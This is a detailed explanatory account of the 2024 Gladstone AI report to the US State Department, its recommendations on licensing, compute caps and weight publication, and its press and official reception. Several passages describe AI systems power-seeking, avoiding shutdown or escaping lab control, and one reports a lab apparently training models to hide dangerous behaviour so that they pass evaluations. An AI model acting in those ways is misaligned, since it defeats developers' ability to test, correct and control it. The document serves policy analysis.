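# The 2024 Gladstone AI Report to the State Department: Its Press Launch and Its Reception in Congress

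## What the report was, who wrote it and what it asked Congress to do

The Gladstone report is the common name of Harris, Harris and Beall's *Defense in Depth* (2024), a policy study of catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). The US State Department commissioned it from Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy that briefs American officials on AI. Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. Nothing in it becomes policy unless the government adopts it, a point included in a disclaimer on the first page. *Defense in Depth* calls for a new federal agency with power to license the most capable AI models, a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, and possible prison terms for people who publish the inner workings of powerful models.

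### The firm and the commission

Two of the authors, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, are brothers who had earlier run an AI start-up. It went through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme for young companies, when Sam Altman, later chief executive of OpenAI, was in charge there. Their co-author Mark Beall told VentureBeat that he had once headed AI policy at the Defense Department. The three founded Gladstone AI, which GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates to 2021. Beall was chief executive before Jeremie Harris and had left the firm by the day of publication.

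TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* gives the fullest account of how the report was commissioned, relying on the Harrises' own recollection for the early part. The brothers began briefing officials in 2021. They said many attendees at the first sessions agreed that the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 they found an office with that responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Some of its teams have a mandate across agencies to deal with risks from new technologies.

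Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, provides some outside support for the claim that Gladstone was early. In a Gladstone AI press release, he credits the team with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT came out. Gladstone chose the testimonial, so Bunnell is a favorable source, but he is also a named former official describing briefings at a department other than State.

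In October 2022, after briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. Gladstone, the firm that had given the briefings, won the tender. Public records show a federal contract worth $250,000, which TIME dates to November 2022. TIME asked the department what it had decided about the list but got no answer.

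Published accounts of the start date differ by a month, and the tender explains most of the difference. VentureBeat says the work began in October 2022. *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, on beSpacific, gives the same month and adds that this was a month before the release of ChatGPT. GZERO Media and TIME say the study was commissioned in November. On either date, the bureau had sought a study before ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, so the tender cannot have been a reaction to it.

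The State Department also funded a 128-page companion study, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), which Gladstone submitted on 3 November 2023, before the action plan. It sets out the technical background and the case for alarm. Its title page describes the funding as a grant, whereas TIME calls it a contract. Under a contract the government buys something for its own use, while a grant supports someone else's work. But TIME had public records to go on, and a tender normally ends in a contract.

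The report relies heavily on interviews for its evidence. Over thirteen months, the team spoke with more than 200 people: officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff at large cloud providers and AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and formal and informal contacts at the companies that build the most capable models. *On the Gladstone Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2024), reproduces a thread that Edouard Harris posted at the launch. Harris explained that the team wanted to get past policy staff and leadership to individual researchers, many of whom, he wrote, were far more worried than their employers admitted in public. Many of them talked on condition of anonymity, and a handful also gave informal estimates of the odds of catastrophe.

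This method can reveal things that companies would never put in a press release, but it is hard for anyone else to check. The executive summary lists the kinds of people the team met but not how many of each, so a reader cannot work out how many of the 200 worked at an AI company or what share of those were alarmed.

### Two risks and a race

Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction" and sort them under two headings.

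Weaponization means people using AI to carry out attacks. The action plan covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks, as well as swarms of robots. The companion survey adds disinformation campaigns, psychological manipulation and the use of 3D printing to get around controls on supplies. The survey's most important point for policy concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, and Harris and colleagues estimate that adapting a powerful model for harmful use costs hundreds of dollars. If that is right, almost all of the protection lies in keeping the weights out of the wrong hands.

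Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. The survey describes three ways this could happen. Developers may give a system an objective that fails to capture what they meant (outer alignment failure). The system may learn a different objective from the one they gave it (inner alignment failure). And a capable system may seek power whatever its final goal, since having resources and avoiding shutdown are useful for almost any goal. There is less evidence for this risk than for weaponization. The full text acknowledges that the size of the risk is uncertain and that, with no direct evidence either way, its argument rests on theory.

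The report argues that competition between companies makes both risks worse, because the first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI system that could do most tasks at or above human level), can expect to take most of the economic reward. Every company therefore gains by scaling up as fast as it can and gains nothing directly from spending on safety or security, although the report acknowledges that some spend on both out of genuine concern. Security falls behind, so a foreign state or criminal group may steal a model and turn it into a weapon. Safety research also falls behind, so a company may build a system it cannot control.

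The executive summary supports its account of the companies' aims and fears with public statements, including OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of a team to work on controlling superhuman AI and Anthropic's September 2023 scaling policy. These documents show that the companies took loss of control seriously. The summary's only source for the danger of theft from poorly secured companies is Gladstone's own survey, so that part of the case depends on the interviews.

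### The recommendations

The plan has five "lines of effort". Interim safeguards come first, to give the government time to build expertise and basic oversight. Congress then puts permanent rules into law, and diplomats extend the rules abroad. The title comes from the engineering principle that several overlapping protections should stand between a hazard and a disaster, so that no single failure is fatal. The authors called some of their measures unprecedented and wrote that some might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists. They also wrote that existing offices could take over the work of several of the new bodies.

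Gladstone put the executive summary online and gave out the full text on request. The summary mentions licensing but leaves out the cap on computing power and the ban on publishing weights, so anyone who read only the summary would have missed both proposals. They are in the full 247-page document, which TIME obtained before publication.

The proposed interim safeguards included an AI Observatory to track the field for the government and provisional safety and security rules for developers, overseen by an interagency task force. The authors thought AI was moving too fast for the ordinary policy process, so they wanted the executive branch to begin on its own, within one to three years. In the full text, they name four statutes that might give it the authority, including the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, but acknowledge that these might not apply. Their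 fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily.

**Preparedness.** Officials would get training in AI. The government would also draw up a list of warning signs and contingency plans for particular scenarios.

The report asked Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and issue licences. Most of the report's stricter proposals depend on this agency.

Under the proposed **compute cap**, Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The agency would set the limit, raise it as evidence of safety built up, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. According to TIME, the authors hoped that the cap would also ease competition between developers and slow the chip industry's progress towards faster hardware.

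The full text gives an example with four tiers, divided at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. A model could also be placed in Tier 3 for scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Tier 4, above 10²⁵, was for models that the authors considered too dangerous to develop for the time being. TIME described the example cap as just above the level of Google's Gemini and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The cap appears to be stricter than that, because the forecasting site Metaculus estimated GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put a model already on sale in Tier 4.

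Edouard Harris objected to treating the figures as proposals, writing in an online comment that they were "only examples for illustration". He is right about the text, as the executive summary also says regulators are expected to set their own thresholds. But the figures are the only numbers available for judging how strict Gladstone would like the law to be.

The example is based on the AI breakout timeline, which is the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the current state of the art. Nuclear arms control has a similar term for the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. The example regime is designed to make matching GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. Dividing the Metaculus estimate by 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, gives roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the output of about 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips running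 at 40% of their rated speed. Anyone with more chips could match GPT-4 sooner. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and the authors anticipated this, warning that controls on compute might one day stop working altogether.

Frontier companies would need a government license to train and deploy models above a lower threshold but below the cap. A company that met the agency's conditions could go on building large models, so licensing is the part of the scheme that would have affected ordinary business.

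**Limits on publishing weights.** The Gladstone AI report recommended that the government urgently consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, for instance under open-source licences, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris told TIME that this was an extremely challenging recommendation to make and that the team had spent a long time looking for a way around it. They were persuaded because anyone who has a model's weights can easily and cheaply remove its safety guardrails, and nobody can take back a model after its release.

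The report proposed that developers owe a duty of care under civil law and that the worst violations of the licensing rules be crimes. In an emergency, the agency could suspend licences, order a company to halt work or, at the extreme, impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the emergency later proved unfounded.

The report described the regulation of high-end chips as possibly the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. It suggested that the government explore granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that would reveal their use in a large training run. This would give the government a way to enforce the cap. The report acknowledged that if Washington goes too far with export controls, foreign buyers will turn to foreign chipmakers and the United States will lose its hold on the supply chain.

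The report recommended federal funding for AI safety research, including work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The government would also develop technical standards. More controversially, the new agency could consider blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient. The report acknowledged that this could hurt the American industry and might be unworkable.

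The last line of effort is to write the safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would verify compliance, and allies would jointly control the supply of chips.

Harris and colleagues assign the interim safeguards to the executive branch, and they assign the new agency and liability rules to Congress. The ordinary division of powers determines which branch would handle the other measures.

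| Measure | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, observatory, task force | The executive, if existing statutes stretch that far |
| Training, warning signs, contingency plans | The executive |
| Tighter chip export controls | The executive, under existing export law |
| Safety research and standards | The executive, with money from Congress |
| New agency and licensing | Congress |
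| Compute cap | Congress for the ban, the agency for the figure |
| Criminal penalties for publishing weights | Congress |
| Liability and emergency powers | Congress |
| Treaty and international agency | The president, with the Senate's consent to a treaty |

### Congress in March 2024

When the report came out, the United States had no general law on AI and no law regulating the most capable models. Congress had passed narrower measures, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research, and members had introduced many bills on matters from deepfakes to government purchasing.

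The main federal AI policy at the time was an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The example in the Gladstone report would have banned training at a tenth of that level. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out to TIME that existing policy attached extra monitoring and requirements to large training runs but did not forbid any. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders, and President Trump cancelled this one in January 2025.

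Several of Gladstone's ideas were already circulating in Congress. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had published a framework for AI legislation that included an independent oversight body that could license developers of sophisticated models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had testified before their Judiciary subcommittee that July, and the summary of the Gladstone report cites his written testimony. A later bill that included a licensing agency might therefore have been influenced by Gladstone, by Blumenthal and Hawley, or by neither.

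Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had formed a group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop a separate AI plan. In the autumn of 2023 the four held nine closed forums with company executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups, and in March 2024 they were still drafting what became the Senate AI roadmap. In the House, the leaders of both parties had set up an AI task force in February. Any bill that had not passed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025 would lapse, which gave supporters of the report's plan a little under ten months in an election year.

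## The TIME exclusive and the coverage that followed

TIME broke the news of the Gladstone report, and much of the later coverage borrowed from it. The magazine published two articles by its correspondent Billy Perrigo at 1 pm UTC (9 am in Washington) on Monday 11 March 2024. The exclusive covered the report's "extinction-level" warning and its proposed limits on training. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024) covered what people inside AI companies had told the report's authors. Within two days the story had reached CNN, local television and radio, and political websites on the left and right. Several headline writers called the report a government report, although a contractor wrote it.

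### What TIME put first

The exclusive opens with the call for the government to act "quickly and decisively" and the possible threat to the human species "in the worst case". It then makes a comparison with nuclear weapons and spends a paragraph on the interviews. The fourth paragraph covers the policy proposals, starting with making large training runs illegal, followed by licensing, jail for publishing weights, and chip controls. Gladstone's online summary did not include the cap on computing power or the ban on publishing weights, so on launch day anyone without the full text could learn of them only from TIME or from someone repeating TIME.

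The disclaimer comes at the end of the fifth paragraph. The first outside expert, Greg Allen, appears in the eighth, after two pro-regulation poll results from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. TIME gave Allen a summary of the recommended ban on large training runs, and he called the ban "extremely unlikely to be adopted" without some outside shock. Later in the article, he asks whether outlawing open-source release would just send developers to Europe.

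TIME didn't explain how AI might cause a catastrophe until the tenth paragraph. It waited until the next-to-last paragraph to report that Beall, the report's third author, had launched a political fundraising committee that same day to campaign for AI safety laws. A reader would want to know that earlier, since it is relevant to judging the report's advice to Congress.

The TIME article omits the interim safeguards, the proposed international agency, and the report's caveat that its case for loss of control rests on theory. TIME's readers therefore got the plan's most drastic proposals without the steps that were meant to come before them.

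### What the laboratory employees said

The second article leads with workers' worries about safety and their bosses' incentives. It names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as companies whose employees the authors had interviewed, but it does not link any complaint to a particular company.

One person described what the report called a "lax approach to safety" at their lab, which did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another said their lab had inadequate safeguards to prevent an AGI from escaping its control, even though the lab thought AGI might arrive soon.

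The complaint about security is broader. According to the report, many technical staff privately judged that their employers could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their intellectual property. The report also said that without direct government help for the companies, attempts to steal their models would probably succeed, "if they have not already", a clause that raises the possibility of a past theft but gives no evidence of one.

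The accusation about testing comes at the end of TIME's second article, although it is the most specific of the four. Developers run evaluations to check whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaviours. A developer that knows the questions in advance can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it passes. The report argues that teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour in this way is easier than removing the behaviour, so a pass could give false reassurance. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one laboratory's practices judged that the laboratory was gaming its evaluations in this way.

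The general argument about evaluations does not depend on that expert, because a test with known questions is plainly open to cheating. The argument was also relevant to policy, since President Biden's executive order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to set rigorous standards for pre-release tests, and Gladstone was advising regulators not to rely heavily on such tests. The claim that a particular company was cheating, however, rests on one unnamed person's judgment of one unnamed company.

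The complaints about lax safety and poor containment also come from one person each. The report attributes the complaint about security to "many" staff without giving a number. Because the report withholds the names of both the companies and the employees, no company could answer a specific charge, and readers cannot tell whether the problems were spread across four companies or concentrated in one. The companies had not responded when TIME published its story.

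TIME got all of this from the authors, who chose the excerpts and had a policy plan to promote. Jeremie Harris described Gladstone as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers were on a safe path. Those researchers had more reason to seek Gladstone out than their contented colleagues did. Harris told GZERO Media that the team had also spoken to sceptics about AI risk, but TIME's article quotes none of them.

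The employees had a plausible reason to stay anonymous. Harris said many expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. So their accounts are reasonable grounds for an inspection by someone with the authority to see inside the laboratories, but they do not establish what an inspector would find.

Later coverage added detail but no independent source. In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported Jeremie Harris's example of laboratory staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. The authors still would not say which laboratories they meant.

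### CNN and the local stations

CNN covered the story on Tuesday 12 March in Matt Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Egan credited TIME with the first report, but he also interviewed Jeremie Harris, cited the companion survey's example of an AI-run attack on the electric grid, and obtained comments from the State Department and the White House.

CNN's version makes the proposals sound milder. Egan mentions "limits" on the computing power used in training but does not say that Gladstone wanted Congress to make some training runs illegal, and he leaves out the ban on publishing weights. He gives more space than TIME to doubts that Gladstone itself had raised. He notes that disagreement over when AGI will arrive makes policy hard to design, that regulation could do harm if progress is slower than expected, and that lab staff's estimates of the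 odds of disaster were informal and probably biased. But he quotes no outside expert on the report, so his readers had no one like Allen to tell them that the plan was unlikely to pass.

CNN appears to have rewritten its article as officials replied. *AI Could Pose 'Extinction-level' Threat to Humans and the US Must Intervene*, published by the Australian broadcaster 9News, preserves what looks like an earlier version. It describes the report as one "that its authors said was commissioned" by the State Department and says the department had not responded. As evidence of the commission, it quotes the report's disclaimer and cites a 2022 notice from the department's Office of the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which offered up to $250,000 for an assessment of advanced AI's security risks. In the later version, the department confirms that it commissioned the report but distances itself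 from the contents, and the disclaimer and the notice are no longer mentioned.

CNN sells its stories to other newsrooms, and several ran Egan's under its original headline, including KRDO in Colorado Springs, ABC 17 News in Columbia, Missouri, KION on California's Central Coast and KTVZ in Bend, Oregon. News-Press & Gazette owns all four stations, so their coverage is better counted as one widely read CNN article than as four newsrooms judging the report important. The syndicated versions kept the words "State Dept.-commissioned" in the headline. Outlets that rewrote the story were less reliable about naming the source. In Bangladesh, The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans* shortened the source to "Report" and moved the State Department to the line beneath.

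### How the story changed as others retold it

The Daily Mail was quicker than CNN. Time stamps in its picture file names run from 15:16 to 16:57 UTC on 11 March, so it was preparing its article a little over two hours after TIME published. The article, *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat*, drew heavily on TIME and wrongly presented Edouard Harris's remark about how hard it was to recommend a ban on publishing model weights as being about chip controls.

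The next day the Miami news radio station WIOD posted *State Dept: AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat* (2024). The article includes a sentence, in quotation marks, stating that the report advised giving the government new "emergency powers" to control the technology. The report does propose emergency powers, but the quoted wording matches the Daily Mail's headline.

The plan also changed in the retelling before it reached Hot Air, a conservative blog. TIME had described a ban on training above one threshold and a requirement for permission above a lower one. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* cited TIME but replaced the ban with a new agency "putting a leash on" computing power. On 13 March, Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* attributed the leash phrase to Gladstone and said companies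 would need permission to exceed certain thresholds, without mentioning an outright ban. Its writer thought the report deserved attention, but he argued against this softer version of Gladstone's plan because he distrusted a new federal agency and doubted that China or Russia would follow American rules.

TweakTown, a technology site, reported the plan as stricter than it was. It described a limit on how much computing power a developer could have at one time and a requirement to get permission before training any new model. Gladstone's proposed cap applied to a single training run, and its proposed licences applied only to models above a threshold.

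Outlets that used Gladstone's own documents described the plan more fully. Fox Business paraphrased loosely, but it reported the sequence that TIME had omitted, from interim safeguards to law to international rules. WORLD, a Christian news organisation that had obtained a copy of the report, described all five lines of effort in *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*. Biden was in office at the time, but naming his administration in an election-year headline might make the report sound like part of his programme.

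The left-leaning site Common Dreams quoted TIME at length, including Allen's doubts, and embedded a post about the report from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. On 19 March CDO Magazine, a trade publication for data executives, was still paraphrasing TIME's remark about how much the proposals would disrupt the industry. The entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot ran the boldest headline, *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report*.

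Eight of the headlines show how the description of the source changed.

| Outlet | Date in 2024 | Words for the source in the headline | What the article added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 11 March | "Government-Commissioned Report Says" | Names Gladstone and quotes the disclaimer |
| Daily Mail | 11 March | "warns State Department report" | Says the department commissioned it, names Gladstone and quotes the disclaimer |
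| Egan, CNN | 12 March | "State Dept.-commissioned report warns" | Names Gladstone and reports that the department distanced itself |
| WIOD | 12 March | "State Dept:" | Says the department commissioned the report, then that it "compiled" it; does not name Gladstone |
| Fox Business | By 13 March | "US-funded report" | Calls it government-commissioned and names Gladstone; no disclaimer |
| Hot Air | 13 March | "Govt. Report Warns" | Says the government commissioned Gladstone; no disclaimer |
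| WORLD | Week of 11 March | "Report commissioned by Biden administration" | Names Gladstone and the State Department |
| Giant Freakin Robot | March | "Confirmed By Government Report" | Says the government commissioned it |

The headlines in the Daily Mail, WIOD, Hot Air and Giant Freakin Robot did not distinguish the contractor from the government. All four articles used the word "commissioned", so anyone who read past the headline could work out that the government had paid for the report. The Daily Mail did the most to correct its headline, with "State Department-commissioned" directly below it and the disclaimer in the text. WIOD corrected its headline in the opening sentence but then repeated the mistake by saying that the department had compiled the report.

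Calling the report "commissioned" was accurate and suggested that somebody outside the State Department may have written it, but readers could not tell from the word that the department had declined to adopt the report's views. They needed the disclaimer or an official's comment to learn that, and the articles by Fox Business, Hot Air, WIOD and Common Dreams included neither. Common Dreams and WIOD also did not name Gladstone, so their readers could not look up who had written the warning.

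Giant Freakin Robot's "Confirmed" is a worse error than any of these because it turns an argument about a worst case into an official finding. These eight headlines were picked for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors were. Political slant was not the cause, since a British tabloid, a radio station, a conservative blog and an entertainment site all left out "funded" or "commissioned", while Fox Business and WORLD kept one of those words in their headlines.

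### What the exclusive gave each side

Under an embargo, several newsrooms get a document early and agree to hold their stories until a set time. An exclusive gives the document to one newsroom before its competitors. For Gladstone, the attraction was that a reporter would have time to read 247 pages and a reason to give the story prominence. The report was finished two weeks before launch day, so Perrigo could have had up to two weeks with it, whereas the Daily Mail had hours.

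TIME published the story first, and CNN, Fox Business and Common Dreams all credited it. TIME also stood to gain sources, because in both of its articles it invited worried laboratory employees to contact the reporter on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

Gladstone got attention but lost some control over emphasis. TIME put the cap on computing power first among the recommendations, and the summary's more gradual plan did not lead the news. This can hardly have surprised the authors, since they discussed their most contentious proposals with Perrigo.

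The arrangement also delayed independent scrutiny. Allen, who had received a summary, was the only outside expert in TIME's coverage on the first morning. Business Insider's *Experts react to report that AI could end humans* (2024) gathered specialists' opinions on 13 March. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) followed with an interview with a data scientist on 20 March, more than a week after the warning began circulating.

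Nobody involved appears to have published an account of how the exclusive came about. TIME wrote that it "obtained" the report before publication, which leaves open who supplied it. Gladstone is the most likely source, because the Harrises gave Perrigo interviews and shared excerpts from the employees' accounts, although the State Department had held a copy since 26 February. When GZERO Media asked Jeremie Harris how the report had come about, he discussed the commission, not the launch. If he has explained the arrangement with TIME anywhere, it is most likely in the 24 March episode of his podcast, Last Week in AI's *Nvidia's new GPU, Microsoft pays for Inflection AI, Grok-1 open sourced* (2024), which included an item called "Jeremie's Action Plan".

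## What the State Department and the White House said

The first official statement on the Gladstone report was a notice on its opening page, in place two weeks before the report became public. According to the notice, Harris and colleagues produced the report "for review by" the State Department, and "the contents are the responsibility of the authors". Their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government as a whole.

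TIME asked the department for comment several times and got no answer, so it quoted the notice in its exclusive instead. By Tuesday 12 March, the day after publication, a department official had replied to CNN's Egan, who paraphrased the reply without naming the official. According to Egan, the official confirmed that the department had commissioned the report as part of its constant assessment of how AI fits with its goal of protecting American interests at home and abroad. The official also stressed that the report did not represent the government's views. The reply included no opinion on the danger of extinction or on any of the recommendations.

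Egan also quoted a White House spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, who called President Biden's executive order on AI the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" to gain AI's benefits and manage its risks. She said the president and vice president would keep working with other countries and "urge Congress to pass bipartisan legislation" on those risks. The remarks CNN quoted did not mention the Gladstone report.

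Patterson's call for legislation does not show support for Gladstone's plan. She was repeating the White House's position from October 2023, when it announced the executive order and promised to pursue bipartisan AI legislation. Her words were general enough to cover either a bill on deepfakes or one creating a licensing agency. If anything, her praise for the order suggests a lack of support for the plan, because the order did not forbid any training runs.

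### What the notice means

A notice like this one means that the arguments are Gladstone's and nobody can cite them as American policy, even though the State Department paid for the report and received it. A senator could accurately tell colleagues that the department had commissioned a report recommending licences for AI developers, but could not cite the report as evidence that the department wanted licences.

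The notice doesn't indicate the document's quality, because it doesn't show whether officials had checked the reasoning or found mistakes in it. The phrase "for review" describes the document's purpose and leaves open whether anyone had finished reviewing it.

The words "do not reflect" are better read as a statement that the department had not adopted the Gladstone report than as a rejection of everything in it. Three weeks after the report came out, the bureau that had commissioned it warned in a funding notice, the State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024), that AI systems could help malicious actors obtain weapons of mass destruction. Much of the Gladstone report is about the same danger.

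The department also had a practical reason not to adopt it. Most of Gladstone's stricter proposals needed new laws, and Circular A-19, a long-standing rule of the White House budget office, requires agencies to clear legislative proposals with that office before sending them to Congress. A nonproliferation bureau could not have called for a new regulatory agency on its own authority.

### Routine wording or deliberate distance?

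The notice was probably routine, since contractors for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had for years put almost the same sentences on their studies. USAID's usual version was a little softer, saying that the authors' views did "not necessarily" reflect the government's. This notice omitted "necessarily," which could be read as a snub.

A report from the State Department's own advisers makes that interpretation less likely. The International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the department on arms control and related subjects, produced a 68-page report on AI, arms control and nonproliferation in October 2023. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reported the board's view that AI could improve early detection of hostile nuclear weapons programmes but "is likely to lower barriers to biological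 and chemical weapons development". The board's report carries a notice, as unqualified as Gladstone's, that its views do not represent official positions or policies of the department. Since the department's own panel needed such a notice, a four-person outside firm could hardly expect to do without one.

Jeremie Harris also presented the arrangement as ordinary, telling VentureBeat that it was "standard practice" for national security agencies to commission reports like Gladstone's, particularly on fast-moving technology that the government lacked the internal capacity to understand fully. Harris had a commercial interest in saying so, but agencies do often pay for outside studies. That practice doesn't explain how the department behaved once the report was public, however.

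In November 2023 the department itself announced the advisory board's report, an outside study of AI and weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, it also named the official who had requested the work, Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security. Jenkins's responsibilities included the bureau that had commissioned Gladstone. Four months later, however, the department left Gladstone to launch its own report, did not answer TIME's questions, and spoke to CNN only through an unnamed official.

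The contrast is suggestive, but at least some of it has an innocent explanation. Federal law generally requires advisory committee reports to be open to the public, and the department had no such duty to publicise a small firm's study. The law did not require a press announcement about the board's report either, so it explains why that report became public better than why the department promoted it. The silence may also be innocent, since press offices often miss a magazine's deadline and this one replied to CNN within about a day of publication.

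Another possibility is that the report was not what the department had asked for. Harris told VentureBeat that the department had asked Gladstone to serve as "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". An official expecting technical analysis might well have been uneasy to find prison terms in the report.

The department's paperwork only partly supports this idea. The tender appears to be an October 2022 notice from the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which pays for projects to stop the spread of dangerous weapons. The notice, the State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), does not name a winner, but the bureau, month, sum and subject all match Gladstone's award. The bureau sought a "comprehensive assessment" of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI. The public description does not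 mention recommendations for Congress, but it refers applicants to a longer solicitation for the full scope of work, where the bureau may have asked for them.

In the same description, the bureau told applicants to address accidental harm as well as deliberate harm, "including misalignment". Gladstone's warning about loss of control therefore addressed a subject that the bureau had included from the start.

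The finished plan probably didn't surprise the department, either. The bureau had advertised a cooperative agreement, a form of assistance similar to a grant in which the agency expects to be substantially involved in the work. (The companion survey's term for the money, "grant," is therefore probably more accurate than TIME's "contract.") In a later notice for a different project, the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, the same fund said its involvement could include reviewing major milestones every quarter and regularly advising the recipient, to keep the work in line with the priorities of the bureau and the administration.

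Gladstone may not have worked under identical terms, but there are other signs that it was in contact with the government during the project. The action plan's bibliography lists the companion survey as "Deliverable 2", so the department seems to have been receiving the work in agreed stages. Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone had held workshops where specialists in weapons of mass destruction from across the government "red-team[ed]" its analysis and recommendations, meaning that they looked for weak points. His account is the only evidence of what happened there. If it is accurate, it shows that some officials knew about the proposals in advance, but not that they supported them.

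The notice was almost certainly routine, and it would probably have appeared on the first page even if Gladstone had recommended only staff training. It is harder to say whether the department was also distancing itself from the report. An administration that disliked the proposed ban on large training runs would have had good reason to stress that the report was not its own and to steer reporters towards the executive order, but a press office with no opinion on the ban might have given the same answers. Neither the State Department official nor Patterson criticised any of the proposals in the comments CNN published, so there is no direct evidence of disapproval.

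Correspondence between the bureau and Gladstone in the two weeks between delivery and launch could settle the matter, since it might show whether officials asked for a firmer notice or discouraged publicity. The notices on other studies that the same fund paid for could also settle it. If they also use the words "do not reflect", the absence of "necessarily" is not significant.

### Did AI join the bureau's list?

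The official comments also left open whether the bureau should add AI to the risks it monitors, which was the question behind the tender. This mattered to the Harris brothers, who had long searched for an office that would take responsibility for AI. Adding AI would have made at least one bureau permanently responsible for it, without Congress having to act.

The department did not tell TIME what it had decided, and a search of press briefings found no later answer. The decision could be in records released under the Freedom of Information Act or in the department's replies to members of Congress.

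The State Department posted the security notice on 1 April 2024, five weeks after it received the Gladstone report. The bureau offered $2 million, eight times the budget of the 2022 study, for work on protecting AI developers against the loss, theft or leakage of their systems. Recipients would bring together security specialists and AI developers to agree on good practice, then test the resulting measures at a developer outside the United States.

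The April notice concerns the theft of models, one of Gladstone's main worries, but the report probably did not prompt it. The notice does not mention Gladstone, and five weeks is a short time for a government office to conceive, clear and publish a $2 million competition. The companion survey, which reached the department in November 2023, is a more plausible influence, though the bureau could have reached the same concern through its own work on weapons or from the many other people who were warning about stolen models. The bureau also chose a different remedy. Gladstone wanted the government to impose security rules on the leading laboratories, most of them American, whereas the bureau was offering to fund help for a foreign developer that agreed to take part.

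The bureau's interest was also narrower than Gladstone's. One applicant asked whether the money was for alignment and guardrails or for conventional cybersecurity. In the State Department's *Response to Questions on NDF Funding Opportunity*, officials replied that they mainly wanted conventional cybersecurity and would consider other approaches as a supplement to it. Misalignment, which the bureau had named for study in 2022, was not a priority for this larger sum. Gladstone's argument about loss of control may still have persuaded some officials. The fund exists to stop the spread of weapons, and securing a model's weights is easier to justify for that purpose than research into what the model might do by itself.

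None of this is a formal decision about the bureau's list. The fund says it fills urgent gaps that no other part of the government can, and it prides itself on handling unexpected problems. It could therefore pay for AI projects before the bureau had decided whether to monitor AI permanently, or even after the bureau had decided against it.

But the spending continued later in 2024, when the fund offered $4 million for work on AI models that design chemicals and biological molecules, with a deadline of 12 November. The offer was a response to research showing that models built to find new medicines could also identify substances about as potent as nerve agents. In June 2026, under President Trump, the State Department advertised another $4 million under the same title. The fund was by then part of a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation.

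## The dispute over the report's credibility

Officials had declined to judge the Gladstone report, so the debate over its credibility took place in the press and on X (formerly Twitter). One early target was a risk estimate. Egan reported on CNN that experts at frontier laboratories had privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%.

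### The 4% to 20% estimates

Several companies were predicting AGI within a few years, but Gladstone wrote that they "may also face incentives to exaggerate their near-term capabilities". To get around this, TheStreet reported, Gladstone asked a handful of technical sources for their own odds.

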